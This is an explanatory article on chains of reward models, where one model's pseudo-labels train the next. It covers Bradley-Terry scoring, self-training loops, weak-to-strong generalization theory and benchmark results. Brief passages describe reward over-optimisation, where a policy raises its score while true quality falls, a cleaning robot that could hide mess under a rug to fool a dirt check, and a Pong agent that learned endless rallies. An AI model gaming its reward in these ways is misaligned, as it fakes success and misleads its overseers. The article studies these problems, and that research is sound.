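# Chains of reward models: can a small set of human labels be extended to unlabelled data?

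## What a chain of reward models is

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would rate or rank the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on a limited number of human judgements and then use its scores in place of further judgements, because people can't judge every output the system produces during training. In a chain of reward models, the first model labels outputs that no person has judged, a second learns at least partly from those labels, and the second may then label data for a third. Developers hope this will make a small set of human labels as useful as a much larger one, but each later model may also learn the mistakes of the model before it.

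"Cascading reward models" would be a natural name for such a chain, but the term has no founding paper or agreed definition. Most of the relevant research goes by other names, such as self-training, weak-to-strong generalization and semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

### Learning from preference pairs

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. Developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the model until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

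To connect scores with choices, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends on the scores s(A) and s(B):

P(A over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.3. The difference is 1.2 and e^−1.2 is about 0.30, so the probability that a person prefers A is about 1/1.30, or 0.77. A single score has no meaning on its own, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same probability.

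The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss here is 0.26. If the person chose B, it is 1.46, and training makes a larger correction. In a chain, a reward model also uses this probability as its confidence when it labels a pair that nobody has seen.

The scores usually serve to train a policy, which is the model that produces the outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its outputs score higher. Since the reward model only approximates human judgement, a policy that trains on it for too long can keep raising its score while its true quality falls, a problem that researchers call over-optimisation. The common safeguard is a penalty on how far the policy moves from a reference model, typically the one from which training began. KL divergence measures that movement:

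KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outputs x of P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is the trained policy and Q is the reference. If the reference gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.37 using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models are identical. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, the policy trains on the reward model's score minus a multiple of the divergence.

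### Why human labels are the scarce input

The original reason for learning a reward model was that reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model on the answers and used its predictions as rewards to train the agent. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

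Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The method matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but in Qbert the agent that learned from human feedback never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the method reduced the human interaction needed by roughly a factor of 1,000 overall.

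That saving came from a single reward model trained only on human labels. A chain is meant to reduce the number of human labels that the reward model itself needs. There is still an incentive to do this. Lambert writes that academic studies find machine-made preference data about as good as human data, yet leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset. Machine labels cost a fraction as much as human labels, and their errors tend to be different. As a rule of thumb, according to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Bias is more troubling for a chain because, unlike noise, it does not average out over many labels.

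### Seed labels, pseudo-labels and links

A chain starts with seed labels, which people give to a set of preference pairs. Reward model 1 trains on these labels, then scores both responses in each new pair and marks the higher-scoring one as better. This mark is a pseudo-label, meaning a label that comes from a model but is used in the next stage of training as if a person had given it. Reward model 2 trains on the pseudo-labels, often with the seed labels mixed in. The step from one model to the next is a link. The shortest chain has one link, and a longer chain repeats the step, with reward model 2 labelling pairs for reward model 3.

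In an invented example, a prompt asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Response A says to boil vinegar and water, wait half an hour, and rinse twice. Response B is longer and friendlier but leaves out the rinsing. No person compares the two. Reward model 1, trained on 1,000 seed labels for other questions, gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.3, perhaps because people in the seed data often preferred longer answers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these scores into a predicted probability of 0.71 that a person would prefer B. If the developers keep every pseudo-label with a probability above 0.70, the kettle pair enters the training data of reward model 2 with B as the winner.

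Reward model 2 trains on this pair along with thousands of others in which the longer answer also won. When it scores the pair for the second link, it gives A 0.1 and B 1.9, which makes the probability that B is better 0.86. Reward model 3 therefore trains on the pair with B as a fairly clear winner. The confidence in B has risen from 0.71 to 0.86 without any new human evidence, even though a careful reader would have picked A.

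The same arithmetic can strengthen a correct label. If reward model 1 had learned from its seed labels that missing safety steps are bad, it might have preferred A, and the next model might have learned that rule more firmly from a wider range of prompts. The probability would rise in the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires a check from outside the chain, such as human labels held back for testing.

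### Four arrangements

Several different procedures fit the loose description of reward models that build on one another, and they place quite different demands on human labellers.

In self-training, a reward model labels data for its own next version. In the loop described in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), the model trains on the seed labels, labels the unlabelled pairs, discards pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold, and trains again on the remaining pseudo-labels and the seed labels. Without the discarding step, the model would train on all of its own labels and perform just as it did before. A recent variant, *PerSPL* (2026), resets the reward model to random parameters before each new round. The seed labels stay in the training mix, but what the model has gained from unlabelled data carries over only through the refreshed pseudo-labels.

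A reward model can also label data for a different model, usually a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes a sequence of models of increasing size, in which each model labels data for the next. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies one link of such a chain to reward models. A weak reward model trains on trusted labels, and a stronger one then learns from the weak model's preferences. Commercial developers also use such links. According to *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere trained a reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality samples that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled, and then on about 350,000 better samples whose labels came partly from human preferences and partly from model ensembles. This shows that a company found the practice worthwhile. The first stage used more than ten times as many samples as the second, but that ratio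 is weak evidence of how many human labels the first stage saved.

Self-training and labelling for another model are chains in the strict sense, because a model's verdict becomes training data without a person in between. When a model instead helps a person to judge, the person still gives the verdict, so the number of human labels need not fall. The purpose of such schemes is to let people judge work that they could not judge unaided. Christiano (2017) outlined one in a January 2017 slide deck, as a way of "bootstrapping" reward functions. An expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think for longer to reach better decisions, and the process repeats. Recursive reward modelling, the proposal associated with *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), is another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* draws the same distinction between improving human supervision and generalizing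 beyond it.

Repeated training with fresh human labels is a comparison case rather than a pure chain. One reward model replaces another as training proceeds, but each new one can learn from people who have seen the policy's current outputs. In the work of Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips of the agent's latest behaviour, and the reward model kept updating on their answers. When the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, the Atari agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. Lambert notes that early versions of the language models Claude and Llama 2 also went through several stages of training on human feedback. A chain that costs less but performs worse than this alternative may still be worth using, but only a direct comparison can show how much worse it is.

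### Where the idea and the word come from

Paul Christiano described the underlying problem in a 2016 blog post on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can see its reward throughout training. In the semi-supervised version, it has to perform well on all episodes (complete attempts at a task) but sees the reward on only a small fraction of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper Christiano co-wrote, draws heavily on the post and lists several ways to use the episodes without a visible reward.

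One of them is ordinary reward modelling, which means training a reward predictor on the labelled episodes and using it to estimate the reward on the others, with some allowance for its uncertainty. The paper then suggests applying semi-supervised learning to the predictor itself, so that unlabelled episodes improve the reward model as well as the policy. Chains of reward models come from that second suggestion.

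The cleaning robot that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses as its running example comes close to a chain of substitutes. The real objective is a detailed human evaluation of the room. Asking the person "is the room clean?" is an easier approximation, and checking for visible dirt is easier still. The robot could learn to rely on the easiest check most of the time, if it also learns when that check is valid. Hiding the mess under a rug would break the connection between visible dirt and a clean room, but the paper argues that a robot with a reliable, if rare, true evaluation would have reason to avoid this. A pure chain has no such evaluation after the seed labels, so the 2016 proposal is more cautious than some later designs that built on it. The paper also proposed a simple test, in which an agent sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes and is checked for whether it learns nearly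 as fast as with full information. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* soon extended the problem to robots that must keep learning in places where nobody can easily measure the reward.

The word "cascade" has other meanings in the literature. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it for training one policy domain by domain, first on human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. The method does not depend on one reward model teaching another. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), the "cascading" reward is the product of three terms, so a zero in any one of them makes the whole reward zero. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) surveys work on the cost of running language models, where a cascade tries a small model on a query before turning to larger ones. None of this work is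 evidence on whether a chain of reward models can extend human labels to unlabelled data.

### Two ways to measure success

Researchers on weak-to-strong training usually report the performance gap recovered, or gap recovered for short. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as

gap recovered = (result of the method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

In their experiments, the baseline is the weak model that supplies the labels, and the ceiling is the strong model trained on true labels. For a chain of reward models, suppose the baseline, trained on 1,000 seed labels, agrees with people on 65% of test pairs, and the ceiling, trained on 20,000 human labels, agrees on 75%. If the last model of the chain reaches 74%, the chain has recovered 9 of the 10 percentage points, so the gap recovered is 0.9.

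The label multiplier is the number of human labels that ordinary training would need to match the chain's result, divided by the number that the chain used. Measuring it requires training the final model directly on increasing amounts of human data to find how many labels it needs to reach 74%. The figures above don't establish that the 1,000 seed labels were as useful as 18,000 would have been. They are compatible with all of the following cases.

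| Human labels with which ordinary training reaches 74% | Gap recovered | Label multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 16,000 | 0.9 | 16 |

The difference between 4 and 16 comes from the shape of the learning curve. If accuracy rises quickly and then flattens, a few more human labels would have closed most of the gap. The result in the first row can occur when the last model is larger than the first model. That larger model might have reached 74% if trained directly on the same 1,000 seed labels, in which case the pseudo-labels added nothing. An experiment that reports only the weak model, the student and the ceiling cannot rule this out.

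The label multiplier has a close precedent in research on pre-training. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much Python code a model trained from scratch would need to match one that had first trained on ordinary text. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the earlier training on text was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the model had received. This multiplier shrank as the Python dataset grew, and the paper's fitted formula implies that ten times more Python cuts it by a factor of about 6.6, at least while data remains scarce. The paper tested only Python and did not study learning from labels, so the figure does not carry over to reward models. The pattern may well carry over, though, so a label multiplier means little without the number of seed labels.

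## Why machine labels might teach more than the human labels behind them

Reward model 1 computes its pseudo-labels from the seed labels and information already in the model, with no new human input. A natural objection is that reward model 2 therefore can't learn more about human preferences than the seed labels contained.

The objection rests on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Suppose a procedure produces Z from Y, with no other access to X. Then

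I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In plain words, processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. Here X is what people prefer, Y is everything the developers hold once the human labelling stops, and Z is the set of pseudo-labels. A thousand seed labels, each recording one of two choices, contribute at most 1,000 bits of information, and a million pseudo-labels can't raise that figure.

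The inequality holds for every pure chain, but it does not directly limit accuracy. The printed digits of a sudoku already determine the empty squares, so filling them in adds no information, yet the completed grid is more useful. Y also includes the pretrained language model and the unlabelled pairs as well as the seed labels, and reward model 1 may have used all of them poorly. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, point out that a student often outperforms the model that labelled its data, even though the student receives no further information about the true labels. Any such gain must come from pretraining, the unlabelled inputs, or fuller use of the seed labels.

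### Knowledge from pretraining

A language model trained on a large amount of text can probably already distinguish a polite answer from a rude one, or a complete proof from one with a gap. If so, the human labels mostly show which distinctions matter, and a few labels may be enough.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example in which the student's prior knowledge determines whether it can outperform its teacher. The teacher is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse holds, and otherwise gives no label. A student that sees only word counts can put all its weight on those two words, in which case it copies the rule perfectly and learns nothing about the reviews the rule leaves unlabelled. A student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained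 model that turns text into numerical representations of its meaning, can do better than the rule from the same labels.

This reply is strongest when the student is the more capable model, because its pretraining can supply what the teacher lacked. When a reward model labels data for its own next version, both share the same pretraining, so any gain depends more on the unlabelled data.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the same theory and attributes the gain to examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. Suppose a bad answer is both rude and unsafe. A weak teacher may reject it only because it is rude, but a stronger student can learn from that label that unsafe answers are bad, and then reject unsafe answers that are polite. If the unlabelled data contains few such overlapping examples, the student has little chance to learn the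 harder pattern.

### Averaging out mistakes

Another reply is that a student can average out its teacher's mistakes. If a teacher has an independent 20% chance of mislabelling each of five similar pairs, the majority of its labels is wrong only about 6% of the time. But averaging doesn't help if the teacher gets the five pairs either all right or all wrong, because the majority is then still wrong 20% of the time.

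Lang and colleagues reject the usual picture of noisy labels because a fixed teacher model that mislabels a pair will mislabel it again, however often developers query it. Averaging can only work across different inputs, so it requires similar pairs that the teacher labels correctly. In the theory of self-training, this requirement becomes a condition on the data.

### The expansion condition

Wei and colleagues call two examples neighbours if small changes, such as slight alterations to an image, can bring them together. Their expansion condition requires every small set of examples within a class to have a much larger set of neighbours in that class. For class i and any set V that makes up no more than a fraction a of the class,

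P_i(neighbours of V) ≥ min(c · P_i(V), 1)

Here P_i is the share of class i that a set covers, and c is the expansion factor. If V is the 5% of a class that the teacher mislabels and c is 6, V and its neighbours must cover at least 30% of the class. At least 25% of the class is then made up of correctly labelled neighbours of V, at least five times as many as the mislabelled examples.

The theory also needs separation, which means that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. The symbol μ stands for the largest share of examples for which a small change crosses a class boundary. Finally, the student must fit the pseudo-labels while paying a penalty for treating neighbours differently. If the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class and the expansion factor exceeds 3, the best student under this objective satisfies

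student error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · teacher error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

In this bound, c is the smaller of the expansion factor and the reciprocal of the teacher's worst error rate in any class. If the teacher mislabels 10% of every class, c = 6 and μ = 1%, the student's error is at most 6.4%. If the conditions held again at each further link, the bound would fall to about 5% after the second link and level off at 4%. Each added link therefore lowers the bound by less, even in this ideal case, and lowering the 4% limit would require better separation.

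Wei and colleagues also prove that a student can sort examples into nearly the right classes with no labels at all, if expansion and separation hold and no class is too rare. Human labels would then be needed only to match each group to its class. For linear models, the survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a related result in which unlabelled data reduces the number of observations needed to reach the true classifier. This kind of theorem would justify a label multiplier above 1, but it depends on assumptions about the starting model and the amount of unlabelled data.

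### When a student corrects its teacher

Lang and colleagues analyse a teacher that may leave some examples unlabelled, as happens when developers discard a reward model's less confident verdicts. They cover two possible gains. In pseudo-label correction, the student makes fewer mistakes than the teacher on examples the teacher labelled. In coverage expansion, the student also performs well on examples the teacher left unlabelled.

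Correction requires expansion between the examples that the teacher labelled correctly and those it got wrong. With an expansion value of 0.8, a set containing half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The condition only has to hold for sets that the student could actually produce by its pattern of right and wrong answers. Within one class, the student's error then satisfies

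student error ≤ d + α · (1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) · u

Here α is the teacher's error rate, d is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, c is the expansion value, and u is the share of examples on which the student treats neighbours inconsistently. The theorem also limits how large d and u can be. With α = 0.2, d = 0.15, c = 0.8 and u = 0, the student's error is at most 0.11, just over half the teacher's. A student that copied every one of the teacher's mistakes would have to treat many neighbouring examples differently, which would break the consistency requirement. The student corrects the teacher's mistakes when copying them would make it worse at fitting the teacher's correct labels.

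Lang and colleagues tested the theory on the film-review rule, using paraphrases as neighbours. For negative reviews, the expansion value was 0.85, the teacher's error was 11%, and the student's error was 4% in the worst of five training runs. For positive reviews, the expansion value was only 0.50, the teacher's error was 33%, and the student did slightly worse, at 35%. The bound correctly indicated both results. On reviews that the rule had not labelled, the student's worst error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

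So a single link corrected one kind of mistake and slightly worsened another. Averaging the two classes would show the error falling from 22% to 19.5% and hide the increase in one of them. The experiment was small, and its method of measuring expansion is a heuristic that may miss the worst case, but it shows that the conditions can be checked against data.

### Where preference data may break the conditions

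Neither theory was built for preference pairs, where several of their assumptions look doubtful. Both assume that every example has one correct label, but people often disagree about which response is better. When two responses are equally good, the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, so the pair has no correct label.

Separation is also fragile. Deleting "rinse twice" from the instructions for descaling a kettle removes only two words but may reverse the preference. Developers could count only faithful paraphrases as neighbours, but people also judge wording and tone, so a paraphrase can still reverse a close preference.

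More seriously, expansion may fail because the teacher's mistakes cluster together. If a teacher overrates long, friendly answers, it will tend to overrate the paraphrases of a long, friendly and wrong answer, since most of them will be long and friendly too. The student then has few correct labels nearby to learn from.

The teacher may also be too weak. A reward model that agrees with people on 65% of pairs has an error rate of 35%, above the one-third limit in Wei and colleagues' theorem. Being below that limit is sufficient but not necessary, so such a chain might still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) shows that a similar condition applies to preference data, where a score threshold can give sound pseudo-labels once the model separates winning from losing responses by a large enough margin. Chains with very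 few seed labels most need the extra data, but they may not start with that margin.

Finally, the usual Bradley-Terry loss does not penalise a student for treating neighbouring examples differently. Pretraining may still make the student consistent enough, and Lang and colleagues extend their results to students that treat most examples like most of their neighbours. Whether a reward model is consistent enough would have to be measured.

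### What labelled comparisons reveal about other responses

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of reward models that represents the possible responses to a prompt as points in a network. Some links between points are human comparisons, and others are similarities the model learned in pretraining, such as two answers having nearly the same meaning. To estimate how people would compare two responses that nobody has compared, the reward model in effect follows a path of links between them.

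Qiu and colleagues give the example of a person who rates "Python is the best language" about 10 points above the same claim for Java, and the claim for Java about 5 points above the one for C. Linking these comparisons into a path implies a gap of about 15 points between Python and C, although nobody asked about that pair. Each step is uncertain, and the variances add up along the path. Qiu and colleagues call the variance of the best path the inference distance. It is large for responses far from any human comparison, so the model's scores for them are little more than guesses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, likewise describes a reward model's outputs as underdetermined outside the range its data covers.

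How fast the uncertainty falls as people add comparisons depends on how the responses are connected. In one case that Qiu and colleagues analyse, the bound on the average inference distance shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that power is 1, halving the bound requires going from a thousand comparisons to a million. In another case, with more diverse responses, the bound shrinks with a power of the number itself, apart from logarithmic factors, so extra comparisons help much more.

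This picture also suggests that a pseudo-label adds a direct link between two responses, but that the preference it records comes from a path already in the network. If reward model 2 treats the link as a new human comparison, the measured uncertainty falls although the evidence hasn't changed. The pseudo-label can still help if training on it gives the student better similarity links, for example because the student is a larger model or because the unlabelled pairs reveal relationships that the first model missed. This argument extends the theory, and Qiu and colleagues do not prove it.

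Their experiments do show that the choice of pairs matters. They tested pairs of independently written responses against pairs from a tree, in which responses share an opening and then branch. Each dataset had about 20,000 pairs for each of three tasks. Policies trained with the tree-based reward models beat the others 65% of the time on average, and they answered 51% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 43% for the others. GPT-4 labelled the pairs in place of people and also judged which policy won, so the result is more about how the data was arranged than about human preferences. It still offers an alternative to a chain, since developers can get more from a fixed number of labels by choosing better pairs for people to judge.

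### Gains without human preference labels

If pretraining and unlabelled text supply much of the knowledge, a reward model should improve even without seed labels. Fan, Li and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (2026), using web pages about mathematics. They cut the text into passages of 1,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) and split each into an opening and a continuation. The reward model learned to score the true continuation above continuations from other passages. Each batch had 32 passages, so each opening had one true continuation and 31 false ones, giving 992 comparisons per batch without any labelling. The training set had 11 million tokens, or roughly 7,000 passages.

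Fan and colleagues evaluated the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks good responses above worse ones. A model built on Llama-3.2-3B improved on its untrained starting point by 7.7 points overall, 16.1 in mathematics and 5.4 in safety. These are peak gains during training, so they are somewhat flattering. The gain also depended on difficult comparisons. When the researchers split passages only at sentence boundaries, which they say made the false continuations easier to spot, the overall gain fell to 0.8 points.

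The Llama model's final score was still low, at 36.2. Skywork's reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scored 74.7. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the web text reached 57.0, but it started from a version already tuned to follow instructions, so human judgements may have influenced the model before the experiment began.

The researchers also used the Qwen reward model to train two policies on mathematics problems, and included a version of the model with no reward training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two test sets, MATH and the easier GSM8K.

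| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 7B, no reward training | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

On MATH, the smaller policy gained 13.1 points from a reward model with no reward training, and only 2.1 points more when that model had trained on web text. The pattern was weaker for the larger policy, which gained 0.5 points from the untrained version and 1.4 from the trained one. Each figure is the best result over five passes through the training data. Even so, a rise in policy performance is poor evidence that a reward model has learned from its labels, unless the experiment includes an untrained reward model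 for comparison.

An earlier method, *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), produced larger gains on an older version of the benchmark. It started with human-written instructions and no preference labels. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote one response to each instruction and another that was meant to be worse, then judged the pair and explained its reasoning. The method kept only the explanations that reached the intended verdict, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved judge. Unlike ordinary pseudo-labels, which come from a teacher model's judgments of the responses, these labels come from how the responses were made.

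The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model's score on the first RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3 without preference labels. The same base model reached 85.6 when trained on HelpSteer2, a set of 10,000 human annotations. People still influenced the method, however. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that many methods of this kind keep a supervised starting model, human-written prompts, or a human-defined judging format.

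These controls help test claims of amplified annotation by showing how much the seed labels contribute. The earlier example included a case where a chain reached 74% agreement with people and had a label multiplier of 16. If the same procedure reaches 73% with no preference labels, the seed labels added only one percentage point. The procedure would still save human work, but mainly because of pretraining and its own design. There would be little reason to expect doubling the seed labels to double the benefit, or to expect the method to work for preferences that ordinary text doesn't reflect.

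A chain that needs seed labels should also beat the cheap alternative of using a general-purpose model as a judge. Fan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could label ten common preference datasets, about 850,000 pairs in total, for just under $2,000. They also cite a paper on the limits of such judges by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), whose title includes the claim that a language model as judge "won't beat twice the data". That paper concerns evaluating models rather than training them, so it doesn't cap a chain's label multiplier, but it is a reason to doubt very large ones.

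### When a link can add something

The theory and the controls suggest the following conditions for a link to extend human labels. Each condition can be tested with held-out human labels and a few more training runs.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The link draws on knowledge that the teacher lacked or had not used. | Train the student directly on the seed labels. The chain should do better. |
| The teacher is accurate enough on every important kind of pair. The theorem of Wei and colleagues requires less than one-third error in each class. | Report the teacher's errors separately for each kind of pair, such as those in which the longer answer is worse. |
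| The teacher's mistakes lie close to pairs that it labels correctly. | Paraphrase the pairs that it gets wrong, without changing which response people prefer, and count how often its verdict becomes correct. |
| The student resists the teacher's mistakes. | Compare how often the student departs from the teacher's wrong labels and from its correct ones. |
| The gain depends on the human labels. | Repeat the procedure without seed labels, or with their verdicts shuffled. The gain should shrink substantially. |

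## Self-training: a reward model that labels its own data

Self-training is a demanding test for a chain because the student has the same pretraining as its teacher. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* tested such a chain by hiding most of the labels in a set of preference data, running the chain, and comparing the result with a model trained on all the labels.

### The training loop

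The data came from eight public preference datasets with about 700,000 pairs. Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, received one-sixteenth of the labels, or 43,750. The smaller Gemma-2B received a quarter, or 175,000. Each reward model reads a prompt with two responses and outputs the letter A or B, rather than scoring each response separately. Its probability for the letter it chose serves as its confidence. After training each model on its seed labels, the researchers ran three rounds of self-training. In each round, the model labelled the whole unlabelled pool afresh, and the researchers discarded labels with confidence below 0.8 before retraining it.

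Each new reward model starts from the original language model rather than the previous reward model, because a second pass over the same data tends to cause overfitting. One round therefore affects the next only through the pseudo-labels. A pair that misses the threshold in one round can enter the training data later, and a pair that passed can later be dropped or relabelled.

### Why the model discards some of its labels

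If the model kept every pseudo-label, training on them would not push it to change which response it ranks higher. Each pair pushes the model in proportion to the difference between the label and the predicted probability. In the kettle example, reward model 1 gave response B a probability of 0.71. If the pseudo-label were also 0.71, the difference would be zero and the pair would have no effect. This loop rounds the label up to 1, so the difference is 0.29 and training makes the model more confident in B. The same is true of every other pair, so the next model can fit all the pseudo-labels by ranking the responses as the last one did.

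A threshold of 0.8 keeps the kettle pair out of the training data. The next model learns from the seed labels and from pairs on which its predecessor was more confident, and may then judge the kettle pair differently. The discarded labels should also contain a higher share of mistakes than the kept ones if the model is well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The threshold does not remove mistakes that the model makes confidently.

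After training on its seed labels, Gemma was underconfident in the middle of the range, and most of its probabilities for the correct answer were near 0.5. This made the threshold stricter than it looks. Three rounds later, its probabilities had moved towards the correct answers and matched its accuracy more closely, so the added confidence was at least partly justified.

The argument for discarding labels is not conclusive, because it assumes that the next model fits the pseudo-labels exactly. The theory of Wei and colleagues depends on the student's labels differing from some of its teacher's. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the threshold contributes in practice, and later work found surprising results.

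### Results on RewardBench

The researchers tested their models on the original RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Guessing scores about 50%. The table gives the average over four categories, the score in the Chat Hard category, and the approximate number of pseudo-labels that passed the threshold.

| Training | Llama average | Llama Chat Hard | Llama pseudo-labels | Gemma average | Gemma Chat Hard | Gemma pseudo-labels |
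|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.99 | 53.29 | 0 | 48.34 | 50.00 | 0 |
| Seed labels only | 68.83 | 40.79 | 0 | 52.44 | 35.96 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 78.98 | 52.85 | 51,000 | 55.34 | 37.06 | 135,000 |
| Round 2 | 82.78 | 64.04 | 247,000 | 62.24 | 37.06 | 231,000 |
| Round 3 | 84.19 | 59.21 | 308,000 | 62.54 | 35.65 | 228,000 |
| All labels | 86.21 | 65.35 | 0 | 65.76 | 37.50 | 0 |

For Llama, self-training recovered 88% of the gap between training on the seed labels and training on the full set (15.36 of 17.38 points). For Gemma, it recovered 76% (10.10 of 13.32 points).

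The gains shrank in later rounds. Gemma improved by 6.9 points in the second round and only 0.3 in the third, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited capacity. A lack of new training data may also have been a factor. The number of pseudo-labels Gemma accepted stopped growing in the third round, with more than half of the 525,000 unlabelled pairs still below the threshold, so the third model probably trained on much the same data as the second. Llama, by contrast, accepted another 61,000 pseudo-labels in its third round and gained 1.4 points.

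Gemma's final Chat Hard score of 35.65 is worse than guessing. The score had already fallen from 50 to about 36 after training on the seed labels, so self-training did not cause the drop. Even training on every label only raised it to 37.5. The researchers explain that longer answers tend to win in the ordinary Chat category and simpler ones in Chat Hard, and that a small model struggles to learn both patterns. The pseudo-labels reproduced this weakness. Llama did much better, although its Chat Hard score fell by almost 5 points in the third round while its average was still rising.

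In a third experiment, self-training did appear to make the weakness worse. PairRM, an existing reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, went through the loop on a different dataset without any of that dataset's labels. Its average score rose from 58.03 to 70.12, but its Chat Hard score fell from 53.29 to 42.98.

Most of PairRM's improvement came from the Safety category, where its score rose from 39.80 to 88.91. It is hard to explain this gain by the quality of PairRM's own labels, because it initially chose the wrong answer on about 60% of the safety questions. The researchers suggest that the unlabelled data filled a gap in PairRM's original training. A simpler shift, such as a stronger preference for refusals, could also have changed its choices on many safety questions at once.

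### How many labels the loop replaced

The chain recovered 88% of the gap with one-sixteenth of the labels, but its label multiplier was only a little above 4, much lower than 16. In a further run in the same paper, Llama trained in the ordinary way on a quarter of the labels, about 175,000, scored 83.72, while the chain scored 84.19 with 43,750. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels between a quarter and the full set, ordinary training would need about 227,000 labels to match the chain, for a multiplier of about 5.

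That still saves at least 130,000 labels. But the researchers chose one-sixteenth because a quarter of the labels already brought Llama within 2.5 points of the full result, which left little for unlabelled data to add. The multiplier therefore comes from a part of the learning curve where a gain was likely. In a separate test with Gemma, one round of self-training on half of the labels nearly matched training on all of them, a multiplier of just under 2. The benefit seems to shrink as labels become more plentiful, as Hernandez and colleagues found for pretraining.

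The saving was also measured under favourable conditions. The seed labels and the unlabelled pairs came from the same mixture of datasets, so the model never had to label an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Some of the hidden labels came from GPT-4, whose ratings make up UltraFeedback, one of the eight datasets, so the chain was partly recovering another model's judgement. The seed set of 43,750 labels was large by most standards, and the researchers warn that with very few labels the first model may be too poor to label the rest.

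### From the benchmark to a policy

The researchers also tested whether the better reward model produced a better policy. They labelled the same data with two versions of Gemma's reward model, one trained only on seed labels and one that had also gone through three rounds of self-training. They then used each set of labels for one round of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, the policy scored 1.41 before training, 1.76 with the first set of labels, and 2.29 with the second. The self-trained model's labels were more useful, but all three scores are very low. The researchers also didn't train a policy with the full-label reward model, so we don't know how much of the gap the chain closed.

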